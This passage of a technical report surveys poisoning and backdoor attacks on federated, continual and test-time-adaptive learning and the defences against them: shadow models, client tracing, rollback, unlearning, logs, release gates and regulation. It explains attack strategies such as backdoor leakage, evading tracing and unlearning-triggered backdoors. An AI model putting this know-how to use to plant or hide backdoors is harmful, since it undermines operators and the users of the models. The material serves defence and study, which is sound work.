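Gradient clipping provided most of the benefit, needs no old model, and had the highest accuracy on clean data. The new defence did about two points better under attack. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to keep the two models' outputs close, but this also weakened the attack in a test without the defence. Under the strictest restriction on the outputs, the final batch lowered accuracy by only 5 points, compared with 30 with no restriction.

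Zhu and colleagues also tested whether natural changes in the data would look like poison. They gave the CIFAR-10 model photographs of house numbers, which it had never trained on. When they compared the current model's outputs with those of older and older copies, the difference grew faster for poisoned images than for house numbers. This is encouraging, but a sudden switch from animals and vehicles to house numbers isn't much like gradual drift. The choice of old copy also matters. With one network design, outputs differed less for poisoned images than for clean ones with five of the six copies saved between 4 and 24 passes over the data earlier.

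The defence also relies on the attacker designing the poison for the current model. The spammers who attacked Gmail simply reported spam as legitimate, and these tests give no evidence that such reports would stand out in the same way.

### Federated clients whose data drift

In a federated system whose clients keep collecting data, training may never end, so a filter for malicious updates has to keep working indefinitely. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) found that existing filters fail over time. Even when they stop most malicious updates in each round, a few get through and the backdoor slowly builds up, an effect the paper calls backdoor leakage.

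As in the toy model of repeated attacks, the effects of the poison that gets through add up if honest training doesn't reverse them, so a filter that removes 95% of the poison just makes the backdoor take 20 times as many rounds. In experiments on handwritten digits with only 3% malicious clients, the backdoor's success rate eventually approached 100% against every existing defence tested, including norm clipping, Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and FLAME. It isn't clear how long this took, because the paper gives the training length as 12,000 rounds in one place and 1,200 in another.

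Stopping training early can prevent leakage. With 3% malicious clients, the model reached 99% accuracy on ordinary digits before the backdoor worked even 1% of the time. But with 25%, the model learned the backdoor faster than the digits. A model that has stopped training also can't adapt to drift.

Wang and colleagues therefore train two models. The main model learns continuously from every client, so it follows drift but also acquires the backdoor. The shadow model starts from scratch, learns only from clients that pass a filter, and stops training early. The system uses the main model's label unless it is the one the attacker is targeting, in which case it uses the shadow model's label.

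The server discards the shadow model and trains a new one whenever the main model's accuracy on the target label changes by more than a set amount. The server doesn't need to distinguish drift from an attack, because retraining the shadow model is a reasonable response to both. The table gives the backdoor's success rate after long training.

| Data | Malicious clients | Best existing defence tested | Shadow learning |
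|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, similar clients | 15% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| Digits, similar clients | 45% | 98.8% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15% | 75.8% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45% | 88.9% | 18.7% |
| Digits, heterogeneous clients | 15% | 99.7% | 3.1% |
| Digits, heterogeneous clients | 45% | 100% | 11.1% |

One test simulated drift by cutting the number of images of four of the digits to a tenth partway through training. With 15% malicious clients, the system stayed 99.7% accurate and the backdoor worked 1% of the time. Using the shadow model for every answer gave much worse results, because it had seen too few examples of those digits.

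The defence requires clients to share information that may need to stay private. Each client sends the average of the main model's internal features for its images with the target label, so the server needs to know that label or have a list of candidates. When clients sent one average for all their images, which reveals less, the backdoor succeeded 57% to 74% of the time with heterogeneous data. The researchers also assumed that malicious clients poison only their data and otherwise follow the protocol, but a Byzantine client could send a false average along with a poisoned update.

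### Adapting to data without labels

In test-time adaptation, a deployed model keeps adjusting to the unlabeled inputs it receives, such as images from a camera with a dirty lens. A common method, Tent, changes a small number of parameters to make the model more confident in its own predictions. In the federated version, each client adapts its copy of the model and the server regularly averages the results.

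Poisoning is harder to notice when clients adapt to live data without labels, because they can't measure their accuracy. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker that sees only the shared model and its own data. The attacker uses the shared model's past changes to predict the next version, then alters its own inputs so that adapting to them will make other clients' predictions worse. It also keeps the internal features of those inputs close to those of normal data, which should reduce the statistical distance that a detector relies on.

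They tested this on CIFAR images with strong artificial damage, such as blur and noise. Five of the ten clients were malicious, and each altered half of its images. The table shows the honest clients' accuracy with Tent.

| Setting | Ten classes | A hundred classes |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.7% | 53.2% |
| Each client adapts alone | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Federated adaptation, no attackers | 81.2% | 68.1% |
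| Federated adaptation, five attackers | 78.0% | 55.2% |

With a hundred classes, the attack removed nearly all the benefit of adapting. With ten classes, the honest clients lost about three points of accuracy but still did far better than without adaptation. In both cases they would have done better adapting alone. Even without attackers, sharing updates barely changed their accuracy. Smaller batches increased the damage, probably because each adjustment depended on fewer images.

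Half of the clients is a very large share for an attacker to control, and none of the four federated methods in the main comparison was a defence against malicious updates. The results of another adaptation method, CoTTA, appeared to fall even more. But they also fell by 3 to 5 points for honest clients that adapted alone, so attackers can't have caused all of the apparent loss.

An honest client could protect itself by labelling a small sample of its recent images. It could then use the sample to compare the shared model with one it had adapted alone, and keep whichever was more accurate. With a hundred classes, the accuracy gap between the two was 12 points, which a few hundred labelled images should usually reveal.

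## Auditing, tracing and repair without a fixed training set

A poisoning investigation often starts when somebody reports a strange answer from a released model. With a fixed dataset, the investigator can re-examine the training data. In federated and continual learning, much of the evidence never reached the operator or no longer exists, so the operator has to decide what to keep before an attack happens.

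### What an auditor can still do

| Task | Fixed dataset | Federated learning | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the data | Yes | No, only the clients and the example counts they report | If the operator logs every batch |
| Inspect an example | Yes | Only with the client's help | Until the operator deletes it |
| Filter before training | Yes | Updates only, and with difficulty if they are encrypted | Yes, but as fast as the data arrive |
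| Repeat the run | Yes, at a cost | Only if the same clients return with the same data | Only with a complete log and all the data |
| Retrain without a suspect part | Yes, at a cost | Without a suspect client, if the others return | From an earlier version, if the later data still exist |
| Test the finished model | Yes | Yes | Yes, but every new version needs testing |

*Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey focused on accountability, gives several reasons for the gaps in the federated column. The data and updates are hidden, and robust aggregation discards information that an investigator might need. For example, a server that saves only the median of each parameter can't later work out which clients moved it. Many systems also let anyone enrol, and often nobody keeps a joint record of data and update versions.

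The survey also describes how a dishonest server can send different models to different groups of clients. An auditor who examines one client's copy may then miss a backdoor in another's, and saved updates can't solve this problem. If the server had to publish a cryptographic hash of the model in each round, clients could at least check that they had all received the same model.

In continual learning, the operator can usually read the data but may have to delete them later. Repeating the run requires both the data and the exact order in which the model was trained on them. In the toy model of forgetting, training on task A and then on task B ended at w = 3, while the reverse order would end at w = 1.

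### Tracing a wrong answer to a client

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) showed how a server can look for the clients behind a backdoor after the model is released. The method, FLForensics, requires the server to save the shared model and all the clients' updates at intervals, by default every tenth round. It also needs one example of the failure, such as a cat picture containing the trigger, which the model labels "dog".

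For each saved round, the server computes the gradient of the model's error on this picture, treating "dog" as the right label. It then calculates an influence score for each client:

s = −(sum over saved rounds of learning rate × gradient · client's update)

A positive score means the client's updates made the wrong answer more likely. But an honest client with many photographs of dogs can also get a high score, because its updates make the model more likely to label any picture "dog". The server therefore computes a second score, s′, for an image of random pixels with the label "dog".

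Suppose the server saved one round, the learning rate is 1 and the model has two parameters. The first parameter makes "dog" more likely for every image, and the second does so only for images with the trigger. The gradient is (−1, −2) for the reported picture and (−1, 0) for the random one.

| Client | Update | s | s′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Honest, many dogs | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
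| Honest, few dogs | (−0.2, 0) | −0.2 | −0.2 |

FLForensics groups clients with similar scores and clears the groups whose average s isn't positive. It then divides the remaining clients' total s′ by their total s, which gives 0.7/1.5 = 0.47, and flags as malicious any group whose ratio is no higher than this. The malicious client's ratio is 0.11 and the dog owner's is 1, so the method correctly flags only the malicious client.

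Jia and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with three attacks and 20% malicious clients. It classified 95% to 100% of the clients correctly. On CIFAR-10, it wrongly flagged nine or ten of the 80 honest clients when it used only the first score. FLDetector, which works during training, did far worse on the same dataset. Against one attack, it flagged all 80 honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones.

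However, the method will accuse somebody whenever any group has a positive score, even if the reported error was an ordinary mistake. This is because the threshold for accusing clients is a weighted average of the suspected groups' ratios, so at least one group always falls at or below it. In one test where the trigger was too small to work, FLForensics missed all 20 malicious clients and accused ten honest ones.

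Jia and colleagues offer a way to check whether an error came from a targeted attack. If s and s′ are similar in every suspected group, it probably didn't. The check was right for 48 of 50 attacked inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary errors. A hospital alliance should run it before expelling a member. The check doesn't work for untargeted attacks, because the errors they cause have no particular target that would make the two scores differ.

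An attacker can make tracing harder by attacking less often. When malicious clients attacked in each round with 20% probability, the method missed 35% of them, but their backdoor worked only 20% of the time. An attacker who knew which rounds the server saves could also behave honestly in those rounds, so the server should choose them at random and keep the choice secret. When the clients are phones, the server may have no record of a particular client. If the server saves one round in ten and a phone takes part in ten rounds, there is a 35% chance that the server saves none of its updates.

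### What the record costs

For 100 clients and a small image model, the saved rounds took up about 15 GB. With a larger model of 100 million parameters at 4 bytes each, every update is 400 MB, so 1,000 clients produce 400 GB per round and 400 TB over 1,000 rounds. Saving every tenth round reduces this to 40 TB. Four hospitals training the same model for 1,000 rounds would produce only 1.6 TB, which fits on one disk. Saving only the shared model after each round takes 0.4 TB, but doesn't record which clients changed it.

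Keeping a record of each client's updates also weakens the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack that recovered 101 of 128 training sentences exactly after FedAvg combined the clients' updates. The attack recovered none when the server used FedAdam, which rescales the change to each parameter, but the paper notes that a different attack might still succeed. A stored update from a single client mixes fewer examples than the combined update, so it should be easier to recover training data from it.

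Jia and colleagues point out that someone who controls the server during training can copy the updates whether or not the server saves them. They acknowledge that saving the updates adds a risk if someone breaks into the server after training. An operator could reduce this risk by deleting old records on a schedule, or by encrypting them so that several members must combine their shares of the key to read them.

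Secure aggregation would rule out this kind of tracing. Chen and colleagues found that platforms without it are common in industry. Operators of those platforms could keep a usable record, but doing so would mean seeing every client's updates.

### Rolling back

Once the server has identified the malicious clients, the simplest repair is to restore a model saved before the attack and continue training without them. But *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that the server doesn't know when the attack began. If the clients were malicious from the first round, the only clean version is the untrained model.

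Crab, a method from *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), starts recovery from a saved model that may be slightly poisoned. It estimates the malicious clients' influence on each saved model, then restores the latest one for which this influence is below a set fraction of the honest clients'. With a fraction of 30%, it usually restored a model from rounds 5 to 7 when few clients were malicious and from rounds 2 to 3 when half were. The original training had 40 rounds, so rolling back avoided only a small part of the work. Starting from a much later model noticeably lowered accuracy because that model had already learned the attack.

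After Crab rolls back the model, the honest clients compute new updates. Crab keeps the direction of each new update but gives it the length of the corresponding old one. To save space, it stores updates from about 60% of the rounds and 70% of the clients in each, which is about 42% of the full record.

### Rebuilding the model from its history

FedRecover restarts training from the initial model but spares the honest clients most of the computation. The server can't reuse their old updates unchanged, because the clients computed them for a model that the attackers had already altered.

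Suppose an honest client's data favour a parameter value of 1, so its gradient is θ − 1. In the poisoned run, the attackers had moved the parameter to 3 by round 50, and the client reported a gradient of 2. In the rebuilt run, the parameter is at 0.5 in that round. Training moves against the gradient, so reusing the 2 would push the parameter down, away from 1. FedRecover corrects the old gradient with

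estimated gradient = old gradient + H × (rebuilt model − old model)

where H measures how fast the client's gradient changes as the model moves. Here H = 1, and the estimate is 2 + (0.5 − 3) = −0.5, which is exactly right.

In a neural network, H is an enormous matrix, so the server approximates its effect using a few earlier rounds for which it has exact updates. Because the errors build up, honest clients still compute real updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that and in the last five. They also do so whenever an estimate contains an unusually large number. Not counting those cases, each client computes real updates in 20 + 197 + 5 = 222 of 2,000 rounds, a saving of 89%.

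In one of Cao and colleagues' tests, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor in a model for handwritten digits. FedRecover lowered the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 1%, with an error rate of 7% on ordinary digits. Retraining from scratch gave the same results. Across the tests, reusing the old updates without correction produced models that did little better than guessing. The four datasets, which contained digits, clothing images, shopping records and phone sensor readings, were fairly easy.

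Later comparisons were less favourable to FedRecover. In the Crab paper's tests on CIFAR-10, with half of the clients malicious, FedRecover was unstable and clearly less accurate than Crab, though Crab reached only 46.6%. In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that FedRecover performed worse than retraining even on images of digits, with six of 20 clients malicious.

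| Repair | Accuracy after untargeted attack | Accuracy after backdoor attack | Backdoor success | Time for untargeted case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% | – |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 90.4% | 0.5% | 790 s |
| Crab | 93.6% | 93.7% | 0.8% | 376 s |
| FAUN | 96.3% | 97.3% | 0.5% | 124 s |
| Retraining from scratch | 97.8% | 97.8% | 0.3% | 406 s |

FedRecover took nearly twice as long as retraining, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the method moves work from the clients to the server and the table shows only total time. Both critical papers also had clients make several passes over their data in each round, whereas Cao and colleagues used one small batch by default. The correction formula treats an update as a gradient at a single point, which is less accurate after several passes. Even so, an operator can't assume that the original results hold for larger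 models.

### Repair from a short history

FAUN, proposed by Zhao and colleagues, repairs a poisoned model without retraining it from scratch. The server averages the last ten updates from each malicious client and uses a small clean dataset to find a direction near that average that does even more harm. It then moves the model away from that direction for ten rounds while honest clients continue training, and finishes with 40 rounds of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy after an untargeted attack from 31.3% to 82.2%, compared with 84.5% for retraining.

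Any client might later be identified as malicious, so the server has to keep every client's last ten updates. In the earlier storage example, that would take 4 terabytes instead of 400. But an attacker who stops well before being caught would leave only harmless updates in the record. The 50 rounds of honest training may also explain some of the backdoor's disappearance, since ordinary backdoors tend to fade anyway.

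All these repairs rely on a separate method to identify the malicious clients. So does *FedUP* (2025), which removes their influence by pruning parts of the model. Cao and colleagues tested how FedRecover handles detection errors. It still matched retraining in most cases, but did worse under plain FedAvg when about 40% or more of the malicious clients had escaped detection.

### Does unlearning remove poison?

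FedRecover and FAUN belong to the wider field of machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never trained on certain data. The field's original purpose was privacy, where the person requesting deletion knows exactly which data to remove, whereas after a poisoning attack the operator first has to find the poisoned data.

Unlearning can fail even when the operator has found all the poison. *Position* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the poison's effects, across several attacks and types of model. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied considerably with the attack. When the number of mislabelled images to remove rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer keep the model accurate.

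Repair is harder when the operator has found only some of the poison. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods quickly get worse when the operator has identified less than 80% of it. Retraining doesn't solve this problem because the rest of the poison is still in the data, and Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that retraining can put the backdoor into the new model too. If an attacker planted 1,000 poisoned documents and the operator found 70% of them, 300 would remain, which is more than the 250 that were enough for a working backdoor in the study of language models by Souly and colleagues.

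An operator who has deleted the training data may still be able to attempt a repair. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, need only a small set of new examples with the same kind of corruption. They briefly train a copy of the model on these examples, which strengthens the unwanted behaviour, and then move the original model in the opposite direction:

repaired model = original − c × (copy after training − original)

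The factor c sets the size of the correction. Mozafari and colleagues report that the method nearly eliminated backdoors with little loss of accuracy. It could suit a continual learner that no longer has its old data, but the operator has to know what the trigger looks like to make the examples.

A backdoor's disappearance doesn't prove that unlearning removed everything a client contributed. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) points out that a backdoor usually has little to do with the other clients' data. Further training on those data may erase the backdoor while other effects of the removed client remain. That may be enough for an operator who only wants to remove the backdoor, but not if the client also mislabelled ordinary examples.

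Unlearning can activate a backdoor. Suppose an attacker's poisoned examples move a parameter by +1, and a second set of examples moves it by −1. The two cancel, so the model behaves normally until the operator deletes the second set at the attacker's request. The parameter then moves to +1, which activates the backdoor. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) demonstrated such an attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 with several unlearning methods, using poisoned images with correct labels. *BadFU* (2025) showed that a federated client can do the same with a legitimate request to remove its own data. Operators who must honour deletion requests should therefore test the model after each deletion.

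### Logs and quarantine for a continual learner

An operator who trains on a stream can keep a provenance log, a record of where each batch of data came from. A useful entry gives the supplier, the time of arrival, who or what assigned the labels, a hash of the batch and the model versions that trained on it. To make tampering visible, each entry can include a hash that depends on the previous one:

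hash n = H(hash n−1, entry n)

If someone changes entry 500 in the log, its hash and every later hash change. An outside organisation that holds a copy of a recent hash can detect this. When a supplier turns out to be malicious, the operator can also use the log to identify which models to withdraw.

A log is most useful when the data it describes still exist. Suppose a model trains once a day, and on day 70 the operator discovers that the batch from day 40 was poisoned. The operator can restore the version from day 39 and repeat the later updates without the bad batch. If the operator deletes data after 14 days, only the batches from days 57 to 70 remain, and the repaired model loses what it learned from days 41 to 56. Saving the models is much easier, since a year of daily versions at 400 MB each takes up 146 GB.

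Quarantine means holding new data for a while before training on it, so that other evidence of abuse has time to appear. Suppose an attacker submits 1,000 false ratings through fake accounts, and the operator closes half of the remaining accounts each week. After two weeks, 250 ratings are left, and after four weeks, about 62. In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, 100 poisoned ratings could make a model accept false financial news, so a two-week quarantine might not be enough.

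Quarantining all new data means the model is always out of date. A month's delay may be acceptable for a medical model, but a spam filter has to recognise this week's spam. The filter's operator could instead quarantine only data from new accounts or unfamiliar suppliers. Honest newcomers would then have less influence at first, as they would in a federated system that gives new clients a low weight.

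### Release gates

A release gate is a set of tests that each new version of a model must pass before it replaces the old one. For a continual learner, it should include the tests on old tasks described earlier, and it can use a golden dataset like Bursztein's. Such tests can stop many attacks that cause forgetting, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the tests.

Like a drift alarm, the gate needs a fixed baseline as well as a recent one. If each version is allowed to be 0.2 percentage points worse than the last, the model can lose ten points over 50 releases without failing a test. A company that releases a version every five hours, as Cursor says it can, would make 50 releases in about ten days.

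Adding tests also causes more false alarms. If a gate has 50 independent tests and each wrongly fails a sound model 1% of the time, it will block 39% of sound versions. Lowering the rate to 0.1% per test reduces this to about 5%, but the gate will then miss smaller losses unless the operator uses more test examples. The operator can investigate a failure instead of rejecting the version automatically, provided the old version stays in service in the meantime.

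Federated systems can use gates too. If the Cancer AI Alliance judged a model only by its average result on the centres' held-back data, it could miss a serious loss at one centre. Requiring an acceptable result at every centre would protect minorities better, but it would also let a dishonest centre block a good model by reporting a bad result.

### What laws and official guidance say

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data, which the Act calls data poisoning, and on pre-trained components, which it calls model poisoning. A malicious update from a federated client doesn't clearly fit either category, though the article's general requirement to resist tampering could still cover it.

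For systems that keep learning after release, Article 15 also requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Article 43 lets a provider specify in advance how such a system may change. Changes within those limits don't require a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's rules.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the first group and August 2028 for the second. Providers can find the date that applies to them in the current consolidated text.

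The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar system for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The FDA's guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, their risks, and how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release each version. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. The plan works as a release gate that a regulator has reviewed, but a poisoned version that passes its tests can still reach patients.

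Other official texts are advisory. NIST's 2025 catalogue defines the attacks and reviews the defences. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI data security. It advises organisations to track where data come from, use hashes and digital signatures to detect changes, and watch for poisoning and drift.

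The joint guidance is easiest to follow when one organisation holds all the data. A company that trains on its users' ratings can log and sign every batch. In a federated system, each client would have to keep its own log, and the server couldn't check the entries against the data. A hospital alliance could require these logs in its membership agreement and send an auditor to each member, but the operator of a phone keyboard can't inspect a million phones.
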